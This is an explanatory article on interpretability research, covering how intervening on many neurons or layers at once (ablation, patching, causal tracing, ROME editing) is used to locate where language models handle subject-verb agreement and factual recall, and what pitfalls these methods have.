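# Intervening on many neurons at once to find the regions of a model behind a behaviour

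## What it means to intervene on several neurons at once

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. One of its main experimental methods is intervention, in which a researcher changes some of the numbers inside a network while it processes an input and measures the effect on the output. Most interventions change one small part at a time. This can mislead if the network spreads a behaviour over many parts, because changing any one of them may have little effect even when the group matters a great deal. The obvious remedy is to change several parts in the same run. This is easy to do on a computer, but choosing the parts and interpreting the result are difficult.

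### Neurons, layers and attention heads

Most of the experiments are on transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single position. The layer adds the results to each list. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the list at any depth as the initial list plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling.

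An activation is the value that one of these internal numbers takes on a particular input. A neuron is the slot that holds the value, though researchers differ on which slots they count. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) counted each entry in the list of numbers that a layer passes on. By that count, BERT, a language model with 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers, has 9,984 neurons: 768 for each layer and another 768 for the initial list. They did not count the units inside the MLPs, which other researchers also call neurons. A "component" is any part of a network that a researcher can change separately, whether a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

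### Why reading activations is not enough

A researcher who wants to know where a model represents some property, such as a word's part of speech, can train a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that learns the best mapping between activations and a set of target features. It is usually a small classifier. The researcher records activations for words whose part of speech is known, trains the classifier on them, and tests it on other words. High accuracy suggests that the activations carry information about the property.

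It may also mean that the classifier has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word one of 45 tags at random and training probes to predict the tag from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Grammatical information in the activations couldn't help with random tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A simpler, linear probe scored almost the same on parts of speech (97.2%) but much lower on the random tags (71.2%). Simple probes are therefore safer, although the linear probe still memorised many of the tags.

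Even a good probe may find information that the model never uses. Ivanova and colleagues give an example from neuroscience: a decoder might recover high-level objects from activity in the retina, although the retina does not recognise objects. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested for this gap in multilingual BERT. They ranked the 768 neurons of a layer in three ways. Two used a trained probe, and the third only compared average activations (for past-tense and present-tense words, for example). They then shifted the top-ranked neurons and counted how often the model's predicted word changed tense but stayed the same verb. For English tense in layer 2, shifting 30 neurons from the probe-free ranking did this in 38% of predictions. The ranking from the probe that generally read the activations most accurately needed 150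 neurons to reach 26%. The information that a probe can read overlapped only partly with the information that the model uses, which fits the advice of Ivanova and colleagues to use probes to guide causal tests, not to replace them.

In a causal test, the researcher changes the model's activations and observes its output. This requires no classifier, so the researcher can't mistake what a classifier has learned for what the model has learned.

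### The 2022 proposal

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used causal tests to find neurons that help a model match verbs to their subjects. Much of their analysis examines neurons one at a time, which they say may oversimplify, since complex phenomena probably reside in sets of neurons (Appendix D, "Limitations"). They suggest that later work use "non-parametric methods which allow one to probe multiple neurons simultaneously", so that researchers can implicate regions of a model and not just individual components.

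Mueller and colleagues give no algorithm and no rule for when a set of neurons counts as a region. They suggest the approach for future research, and it is not yet an established method.

Changing many neurons together was not new in 2022 either. Vig and colleagues had already allowed for it, and the agreement paper does it with neurons that it first ranks one by one. But a way to find the set was still missing. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers typically change components one at a time while they explore a model, and many at once when they want to confirm a hypothesis they already hold. The proposal would bring joint changes into the exploring stage, where they require much more computation.

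Here, "non-parametric" describes a causal test in which no trained part decides what a researcher reads from the model or changes in it. The term has a different meaning in statistics, and Mueller and colleagues use it in contrast to probes with trained weights. The trained weights of the model under study don't count, because the model is what is being tested. A method that trains a mask to pick out neurons falls outside the definition, even if it ends in an intervention. A "region" is a set of components that a researcher tests together as one candidate cause. The components need not be adjacent, so three neurons in layer 2 and one in layer 19 can form a region.

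### What to put in place of an activation

Removing a neuron in practice means overwriting its activation with another value, and the choice of value matters. Ablation is the general term for replacements meant to delete a component's contribution. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some collection of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on an unrelated input, usually repeated with many different inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many insertions. The two methods can give different results in a network with many non-linear steps.

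Zero ablation is the simplest method and has the weakest justification. Zero is not a neutral value for a neuron whose activation stays around 5 on all ordinary text, because the later layers never receive a zero from it on such text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation, because they keep the model closer to its usual activations and remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every input is an English sentence, these methods don't remove the information that the text is in English.

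Patching is more pointed. The replacement comes from a contrasting input that the researcher picks for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites the chosen components with the saved values, and sees how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Components that respond only to what the two sentences share, such as the language or the fact that a place should follow, will not show up. (Usage varies, and Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" as another name for patching of this kind. The two stay apart here.)

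Mean-ablating several neurons at once can create a combination of activations that no input produces, even if each neuron sometimes takes its mean value individually. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so the two neurons never take their mean values together. Copying both activations from the same other input avoids this problem.

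The effect of intervening on a group of neurons can depend heavily on what replaces their activations. Antverg and Belinkov tested the 50 neurons in layer 2 that their probe-free ranking placed highest for Spanish gender. Setting all 50 to zero gave an error rate of 1%. Shifting them towards the activations typical of the other gender raised it to 49%, and in 37% of all predictions the word stayed the same and only its gender was wrong. The region therefore seems unimportant when zeroed but decisive when shifted. The second result may also mislead, since the shift moved the top-ranked neuron by eight times the usual difference between the genders. It may show less about what these neurons ordinarily do than about what they can do under such a large change.

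### Joint effects and interactions

S is the set of components that the researcher changes. The joint effect E(S) is the output score without any intervention (the clean score) minus the score after intervening on all of S in the same run. A large positive E(S) means that the intervention lowered the score a lot.

When the replacement values come from patching, researchers usually use the term "indirect effect" for the change in output when only the chosen components take the values they would have on the contrasting input. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias with prompts like "The nurse said that". In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. To find the indirect effect of a set of neurons, they leave "nurse" in the prompt, give only those neurons the activations they would have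 had under "man", and measure how the ratio changes. They report the relative change and count a rise as positive, whereas E(S) counts a fall as positive, so readers comparing studies need to check which sign convention each one uses.

Suppose a toy network has two neurons, A and B, and its output score is twice A's activation plus B's activation. On the clean input, A is 3 and B is 4, so the score is 10. Over many inputs, A averages 2 and B averages 1.

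| Neurons changed | Score with zeros | Effect | Score with averages | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The single effects add up to the joint effect in both versions: 6 + 4 = 10 with zeros, 2 + 3 = 5 with averages. The interaction of two components is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects,

I(A, B) = E({A, B}) − E({A}) − E({B}),

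and here it is zero. It has to be, because the score is a weighted sum, and each neuron's share of the change depends only on its own weight, its clean value and its replacement. In a network like this, joint intervention would add nothing to what single tests already tell. (The order of importance is another matter: A comes first with zeros and B with averages.)

Real networks are nonlinear, so the effect of removing two neurons can differ from the sum of their individual effects. Suppose the score is 1 if a later component fires and 0 if it doesn't. If the component needs both A and B to fire, removing either neuron lowers the score by 1 and removing both lowers it no further. The interaction is then −1, and the joint effect is subadditive (smaller than the sum). If either neuron is enough, removing one changes nothing but removing both lowers the score by 1, so the interaction is +1 and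 the joint effect is superadditive. Testing neurons one at a time misses this second pair entirely, which matters in practice because components can compensate for each other's loss.

Vig and colleagues changed many attention heads together and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The largest gaps ranged from 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect, so the effects were close to additive. Some pairs of heads may still interact, since positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total.

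### The size of the search

Because interactions are not always zero, a researcher cannot rely on testing each neuron once and adding up the effects. The safe course would be to test every subset, but n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. Three neurons have eight, counting the empty one. Mueller and colleagues count 25,600 neurons in XGLM, one of the multilingual models they study, so the number of subsets has 7,707 digits.

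The number of possible sets grows quickly with set size, even when the sets are small. The 25,600 neurons form about 328 million pairs and 2.8 trillion triples. At a hypothetical thousand interventions a second on a single prompt, testing every neuron individually would take 26 seconds, every pair almost four days, and every triple close to 89 years.

Antverg and Belinkov point out that even a related and seemingly easier task, finding the k neurons that together hold the most information about a property, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Mueller thinks testing every combination is infeasible and suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise. Vig and colleagues had already used greedy search on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. They picked the head with the largest effect, then repeatedly added the head that most increased the combined effect.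 Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and picking ten this way takes at most 1,395 tests. But greedy search can miss two neurons that matter only together, because neither ever scores well enough to be picked next.

### Three choices

So researchers experimenting on a region have to choose which set of neurons to change. They can pick the set using a ranking, the layout of the network, a contrast between two kinds of input or a search, but each method leaves most subsets untried. They also have to choose the replacement values, and the Spanish neurons show that two reasonable-looking options can give very different results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites recent evidence that results depend on such choices and adds that researchers often don't state them.

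The remaining choice is the output score, which can determine whether two neurons count as interacting. Suppose that patching either of two neurons doubles the ratio of "he" to "she", and patching both quadruples it. Measured as relative changes, as Vig and colleagues do, the single effects are 1 and 1 and the joint effect is 3. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects, so the neurons interact. If the score is the logarithm of the ratio, the two effects add and the interaction is zero, even though the network's behaviour is the same.

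## Subject-verb agreement: intervening on the top-ranked neurons together

Mueller and colleagues had already changed thousands of neurons in the same run before they proposed probing many at once, and they cite that experiment as evidence that agreement resides in sets of neurons. To choose the sets, they tested every neuron alone, ranked the neurons by score, and added them from the top of the list. Of the ways to avoid testing the huge number of possible subsets, this takes the least computation, but it selects the neurons in a region by their individual scores.

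English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the doctor observes" and "the doctors observe". A language model that has learned this rule gives the matching verb form a higher probability, even when other words separate the subject from the verb. Subject-verb agreement suits a causal experiment because the researcher can change only whether the subject is singular or plural, and knows which verb form should become more likely.

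### Gender bias first, then agreement

The method comes from Vig and colleagues, who used two procedures for choosing a set of components in their work on gender bias. Top-k selection scores each component alone and takes the k highest. Greedy selection adds one component at a time and accounts for those already chosen, but it needs a new round of tests at every step. Picking 400 of GPT-2 small's 9,984 neurons greedily would take about 3.9 million interventions on each prompt, whereas the top-k ranking takes 9,984. Vig and colleagues tried both procedures on attention heads but only top-k on neurons, which they added 96 at a time.

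Greedy selection comes with a mathematical guarantee under two conditions: adding a component never lowers the score, and each component helps less as the set grows. It then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible for a set of that size. Vig and colleagues point out that their effects violate both conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply. (Two neurons that matter only together violate the second one, since each is worth more once the other is in the set.)

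In GPT-2 small, changing the top 4% of neurons together had the same effect as changing all of them. Changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, but the effects of changing them one at a time added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. Much of this gap may come from measuring relative changes in a ratio, where small effects multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the single effects would add up to roughly 4.0 and the joint effect would be at most 4.7. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts. For the largest GPT-2 model, the same calculation gives 2.9 and 5.4, so some of the amplification may be real.

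In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to subject-verb agreement. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other English models on sentences built from templates. When the verb directly followed the subject, swapping a singular subject for a plural one (or the reverse) changed GPT-2's verb preferences by a factor of 1,000 to 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. The swap had almost no effect in models with random weights, so the preference comes from training.

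Finlayson and colleagues then changed neurons one at a time. In GPT-2, the effects keep growing towards the top layers when the subject and verb are adjacent. If anything separates them, even a single adverb, the effects peak in the initial word representations and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero. The researchers suggest that the model may have separate mechanisms for short and long distances.

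Part of the difference may come from where the intervention takes place. Vig and colleagues change neurons at the position of the word they swap. If the same holds here, the top layer at the subject's position feeds directly into the prediction of the verb when the verb comes next. When other words come between them, that layer has no path to the verb's prediction, so its effect must be zero whatever mechanism the model uses for agreement.

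In larger models, the strongest single-neuron effects were weaker and more spread out across layers. This makes single-neuron tests less informative as models grow. Finlayson and colleagues recommended intervening on groups of neurons next.

### One sentence pair, step by step

Mueller and colleagues took up that suggestion a year later, in five languages. They studied XGLM and GPT-2, which predict the next word, and several versions of BERT, which fill in a blank. One of their examples for BERT is "The doctor near the cars ___ it", where the blank should hold "observes" and not "observe". Their measure, y, is the probability of the plural verb divided by the probability of the singular verb:

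y = p(observe) / p(observes)

With a singular subject the plural verb is wrong, so y is below 1 if the model gets agreement right. The swap-number intervention changes "doctor" to "doctors" and leaves the other words alone. The plural verb is now correct, and y should be above 1. Here is how the measure works with invented probabilities:

| Run | p(observes) | p(observe) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor near the cars" | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |
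| "The doctors near the cars" | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| "The doctor near the cars", one neuron changed | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The total effect is the relative change in y when the subject changes, which here is 6 / 0.2 − 1 = 29. It combines the probability ratios from both sentences. The correct verb is five times as probable as the wrong one after "doctor" and six times as probable after "doctors", which gives the same result, 5 × 6 − 1 = 29. A total effect near zero can therefore mean that the model gives the two verbs similar probabilities, or that it gives the same verb a higher probability whatever the subject. If "observes" were five times as probable as "observe" in both sentences, the total effect would be 5 × 1/5 − 1 = 0.

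For the last row, the researcher leaves "doctor" in the sentence but gives one neuron the activation it has under "doctors". The relative change in y is this neuron's natural indirect effect (NIE), which here is 0.3 / 0.2 − 1 = 0.5. "Natural" means the replacement value comes from a real sentence rather than being a constant such as zero. A positive NIE means the neuron helps the model choose the correct verb, and a negative one means it pushes the model towards the wrong verb. For each sentence type, Mueller and colleagues average each neuron's NIE over up to 200 sentences.

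The formula is the same for a set of neurons. If nine neurons each multiply y by 1.5, as this one does, and don't interfere with each other, together they multiply it by about 38, which gives a joint NIE of 37. This can be more than the total effect of 29 because changing the subject changes other neurons as well as these nine, and some of the others reduce y.

### Adding neurons in blocks

The joint experiment starts from the ranking of neurons by single NIE. Mueller and colleagues set the top 128 neurons in XGLM or GPT-2 (the top 96 in BERT models) to their swapped values at once and measure the NIE. They then add the next block of neurons and measure again, repeating this until the set includes every neuron. The network is then in exactly the state that the swapped sentence would produce, so the final NIE must equal the total effect. For each sentence, XGLM needs 25,600 single-neuron tests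 for the ranking but only 200 joint tests.

They report two points on each curve: the smallest share of neurons at which the NIE reaches the total effect, and the share at which it is highest. For English sentences with adjacent subject and verb, the results were:

| Model | Share to reach the total effect | Share at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% (96 neurons) | 5.8% (576) |
| Multilingual BERT (mBERT) | 1.0% (96) | 8.7% (864) |
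| GPT-2 | 17.5% (4,480) | 25.0% (6,400) |
| XGLM | 4.5% (1,152) | 16.5% (4,224) |

Either point could serve as the boundary of a region, but XGLM's agreement region would have 1,152 neurons with one and 4,224 with the other. The smaller set lies inside the larger because both come from the same ranked list. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

The smallest shares mostly reflect the size of the blocks. One block is 1.0% of a BERT model and 0.5% of XGLM, so the procedure can't return a lower share. Eight of the 14 combinations of language and model that Mueller and colleagues list for these sentences are at this minimum. In those cases the first block was enough, and a few of its neurons might have worked just as well.

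Reaching the total effect is also an easier test than it appears, because a set of neurons can pass it without showing where the model works out agreement. The 25,600 neurons of GPT-2 and XGLM include the 1,024 numbers that represent each word before the first layer. The two English sentences differ only in the subject, so giving these 1,024 neurons their swapped values is the same as typing the other subject. These neurons, 4.0% of the total, are therefore guaranteed to reach the total effect. Reaching it by ranking took more than four times as many neurons in GPT-2, so the ranking doesn't find the smallest set that passes the test.

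The curves also depend on the type of sentence. In XGLM, when the subject and verb are adjacent, the NIE climbs well above the total effect and then falls as lower-ranked neurons are added. When a relative clause with a singular noun separates them (as in "The farmers that the parent loves confuse"), almost every added block of neurons raises the NIE. Mueller and colleagues conclude that long-distance agreement in XGLM is spread over most of its neurons, while short-distance agreement is concentrated in fewer.

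This count may overstate how widely agreement is spread across XGLM's neurons, because it includes the same position once for every layer, and a value can pass through several layers nearly unchanged. Vig and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, where neurons at the same position in successive layers often had similar effects.

Mueller and colleagues also describe these shares as generally similar across languages, but their table for adjacent subjects and verbs only weakly supports this. In mBERT, the peak comes at 2.9% of neurons for Dutch and 29.8% for French. In XGLM, it comes at 16.5% for English and 37.5% for Dutch.

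### A peak of 340 in a model with almost no total effect

mBERT gives the strangest result. For adjacent subjects and verbs, its total effect is close to zero, but the peak of its curve is near 340. The subject's number barely affects the model's output, yet intervening on the right few hundred neurons shifts its verb preferences enormously.

Mueller and colleagues attribute this to interference. Some neurons respond strongly to agreement, and many more have a weak opposite effect, perhaps because they specialise in something else. The researchers infer that studies of outputs alone underestimate how sensitive masked models such as mBERT are to syntax.

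The interference must be real in some form, since the curve can't fall from 340 to about zero unless the later neurons counteract the earlier ones. It is less clear that mBERT has a hidden ability to handle agreement. The ranking puts the neurons that raise y first and those that lower it last, and in any network with both kinds, this order will produce a peak above the total effect. Ranking the neurons on some sentences and measuring the peak on others would show how much of the peak comes from the selection.

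The average could also be misleading, because ratios have no upper limit and a single extreme sentence can dominate their mean. If y rose 68,000-fold in one sentence out of 200 and stayed the same in the rest, the average NIE would be about 340. Taking logarithms before averaging would greatly reduce the influence of such a sentence.

At the peak in English, 864 of mBERT's neurons have values from one sentence and the other 9,120 start from those of the other sentence. Each replacement value is natural, but no sentence produces the combination. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a test for interventions that flip the verb by an unintended route, with agreement as one of its tasks. One group of its test cases spreads an extra push over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so checking neurons one at a time would not reveal anything unusual.

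So the peak shows that changing these neurons alone can greatly shift mBERT's choice of verb. In an ordinary sentence, the other neurons change too, and the net effect is close to zero.

### What the ranking can miss

The researcher changes neurons together in blocks, but adds them in an order based on testing each neuron alone. A neuron that can stand in for another scores low when changed alone, so it may be added long after the other one. By then the set includes thousands of other neurons, and the curve doesn't show that the two belong together.

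Language models hold some syntactic information more than once. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) split the 768 numbers that represent a word in BERT's fourth layer into two halves and estimated how much each half reveals about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half held 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second 2.6, and both together 2.7. If the halves held entirely separate information, the total would be 4.8. Discarding either half would therefore lose little of what the layer holds about depth.

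Tucker and colleagues explain how this can produce a false negative. Suppose a layer holds two identical copies of a sentence's structure, and the model uses only the first. A probe trained on the layer may learn to read only the second. If a researcher then changes the activations the probe reads, the output stays the same, and the model appears not to use syntax.

To fix this, they hid a random part of the activations from the probe at each training step, so that it learned to use every copy. With these "dropout probes", they found that a version of BERT trained to answer questions uses syntax. Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no evidence of this. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no intervention changed the probabilities by more than 1%.

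Ranking neurons by NIE avoids the false negative in this example, because it uses no probe and changing the copy that the model uses would change the output. The ranking can fail if the model can use either copy. Tucker and colleagues' estimates don't show how often that happens, since they measure what the activations contain, not how the model uses them. Their remedy can't serve as the non-parametric method of the 2022 proposal either, because it uses a trained probe to determine what to change.

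### Later experiments on agreement

Researchers still rank neurons individually and test them together, but they have changed how they rank neurons, which ones they count and how they test them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than XGLM. They scored neurons with RelP, which multiplies a neuron's activation (or its difference between two sentences) by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to it. RelP scores every neuron in a single backward pass through a simplified version of the network, which avoids thousands of separate interventions.

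To test whether a set of neurons is sufficient for the behaviour, they keep it, replace the remaining neurons with their average activations, and check whether the behaviour survives. To test whether the set is necessary, they replace the set itself and check whether the behaviour disappears. A set of about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests. The necessity test can also reveal that the ranking has left out neurons that can substitute for those in the set, because the behaviour then survives the replacement.

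The number of neurons needed depends heavily on what counts as a neuron. When Arora and colleagues counted the units inside the MLPs, they needed about a hundredth as many as when they counted the entries in the MLPs' output vectors. They suspect this is because the network applies its non-linear function to each inner unit separately, which gives individual units distinct roles. Mueller and colleagues counted entries in the vectors that layers pass on, where no such function acts on each entry separately. Their finding that agreement takes thousands of neurons may therefore be partly due to their choice of neurons, and the percentages from the two studies aren't comparable.

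In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement during the training of Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from many stages of training. They used sentence openings like "The key to the cabinet", ranked the inner MLP units with RelP on 400 sentence pairs, and tested the top-ranked sets on separate pairs. They measured the logarithm of the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, which avoids the runaway products of the 2022 curves.

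They also replace the two stopping points with a single rule, which is to find the smallest top-ranked set that is at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient. Necessity is the share of the log ratio that disappears when the set's activations are replaced with their averages. They define sufficiency differently from Arora and colleagues, as how far the output moves towards the other sentence's output when the set is given its values from that sentence. In the invented example, the log ratio in favour of "observes" is 1.61 for "doctor" and −1.79 for "doctors". If swapping in a set's values from the "doctors" sentence lowers the log ratio from 1.61 to zero, the output has moved 1.61 of the 3.40 between the two sentences, so the set is only 47% sufficient and narrowly fails the rule.

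In the larger Pythia model, the set had 42 neurons at training step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues estimated these sizes by interpolating between the ones they tested, which were all powers of two. Accuracy on the task had reached 99.0% by step 2,000 and was 94.8% at the end. The set therefore kept changing after the model had learned the behaviour, although its core was stable. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still there at the end of training.

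The 50% threshold is lenient, because a set can pass with nearly half of the effect outside it. Yao and colleagues also report that 18 neurons and a single attention head carry most of the agreement signal in the final model, and that this circuit works on other sentence types and on text from Wikipedia. This is better evidence for a region than a point on a curve is, because they tested the set on sentences that were not used to choose it.

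Mueller and colleagues compared the top 30 neurons for each case to see whether the same neurons handle agreement in different sentences and languages. Different English sentence types shared many of these neurons, and almost none were also among the top neurons for common word pairs such as "police officer". Across languages, the overlap was greater than chance in XGLM, but rarely in mBERT. When they repeated the English comparison with shorter, more common words, they found less overlap than purely grammatical neurons should show, so some of these neurons may respond to particular words.

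*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in seven newer or larger models, using units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Subject-verb agreement shared more units with other types of agreement, such as between "these" and "books", than with unrelated grammatical rules. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

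They also removed the top 1% of units for each of 67 grammatical patterns. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random sets of the same size. The drop ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek. Removing DeepSeek's top units together made almost no difference, even though they reliably distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

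## Factual recall: restoring a window of adjacent layers

Ranking neurons individually can miss those that matter only in combination. One alternative is to choose a region by its position in the network, such as a block of adjacent layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used such blocks to study how the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is non-parametric because it involves no training.

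Restricting the search to blocks of adjacent layers makes it much smaller. A 48-layer model has about 281 trillion subsets of layers but only 1,176 such blocks, and at most 48 of any given width. But the researcher has to assume that layers that work together are next to each other.

### The three runs of causal tracing

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researcher gives the model this prompt and saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them before the first layer). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, which obscures the subject so much that the model will probably answer incorrectly. The third run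 repeats the corrupted one, but the researcher restores the saved clean activations at one place and lets the rest of the network continue from there.

The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the corrupted run. It measures the repair of a broken run, whereas E(S) measures damage to a working one, and the two can identify different components. Removing components one at a time misses pairs in which either one is enough, while restoring them one at a time misses pairs in which the model needs both, because restoring only one repairs nothing.

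Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. These are the largest gains from restoring different parts, with layers numbered from zero:

| Restored | Position | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full state after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
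| Ten MLPs around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention in ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention in ten layers, around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model makes its prediction there, but the effect at the end of the subject's name was new. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

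They restored ten layers at a time because restoring only one layer's MLP or attention had almost no effect, which suggested to them that the information accumulates across layers. Restoring the full state doesn't require a window because the state is a running total. Restoring it after layer 15 restores everything that the embedding and the first 16 layers added at that position, so the 8.7 points in the top row don't come from layer 15 alone.

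A second experiment by Meng and colleagues supports the role of the MLPs without using a window. They restored the full state at one layer while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring one of the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The clean state from a low layer therefore helps only if it passes through working MLPs. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values did not have a similar effect.

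### How the width of the window changes the picture

Suppose only the MLP in layer 17 matters. The windows in GPT-2 XL run from four layers below the centre to five above it, so every window centred on layers 12 to 21 includes layer 17. The plot would then show a plateau ten layers wide, although nine of the ten MLPs in each window contribute nothing.

Now suppose that the MLPs in layers 14 and 20 matter, but only together. Only windows centred on layers 15 to 18 include both, so the effect peaks at four layers that play no part. Restoring five layers at a time would show no effect. The researcher chooses the width, and no width is right for both cases. A ten-layer window also covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of GPT-J, which has only 28 layers.

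Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much of the peak comes from restoring layers together. They restored the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one at a time and added up the effects of neighbours. With a width of five, for example, the total for layer 4 is the sum of the effects of layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest total with the highest effect of a real window:

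| Width | Peak with a window, relative to the peak of the sums |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

Restoring adjacent layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. For a window of five layers, the peak is about 43% lower when the layers are restored separately and their effects are added up, and the single-layer results show only a weak peak around layer 15. A tall peak in a window plot is therefore poor evidence that the layer at its centre has a large effect.

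Part of the gap could come from measuring effects in probabilities. Suppose ten layers each multiply the odds of the correct answer by the same factor, and together raise its probability from 8.5% to 15.1%, a gain of 6.6 points. Each layer alone would add about 0.52 points, for a sum of 5.2. The window's effect would then be 1.27 times the sum of the single effects, even though the layers don't interact on the scale of log odds. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% with other measures too, including the difference between the model's raw scores for two answers (the logit difference).

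They suggest two other causes. When a researcher restores one MLP, the MLPs above it can still add corrupted information, whereas restoring a window overwrites their outputs too. Several layers may also jointly perform a computation that no single layer performs. Only the second cause would justify treating the window as a region with a shared function, but comparing the window's effect with the summed effects of its layers doesn't distinguish between them.

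The apparent location also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts that let them replace one subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, which almost eliminated the clear peak near layer 16. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, though they don't claim that the results with noise are false. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

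Even the importance of the subject's last token depends on the measure. Using replacement and a window of five layers, Zhang and Nanda found that its summed effect was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead of replacement, the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

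### Whether the located layers are the best ones to edit

Meng and colleagues also tested their conclusion by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the MLP's average internal activation at the end of the subject's name. An optimiser finds a value that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that the key produces this value and other stored associations change as little as possible.

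On average over many facts, edits at the subject's last token generalised best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Causal tracing peaks at a nearby layer, and Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation.

The match between tracing and editing does not hold for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J with a window of five layers and edited each fact at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

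There was little variation to explain, since the average success score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. This also weakens the earlier argument, because if ROME can rewrite a fact at almost any layer, its success at one layer is little evidence of where the model stored the fact. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other window widths, with GPT-2 XL, and with scores that test paraphrases and related subjects. They also tried a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

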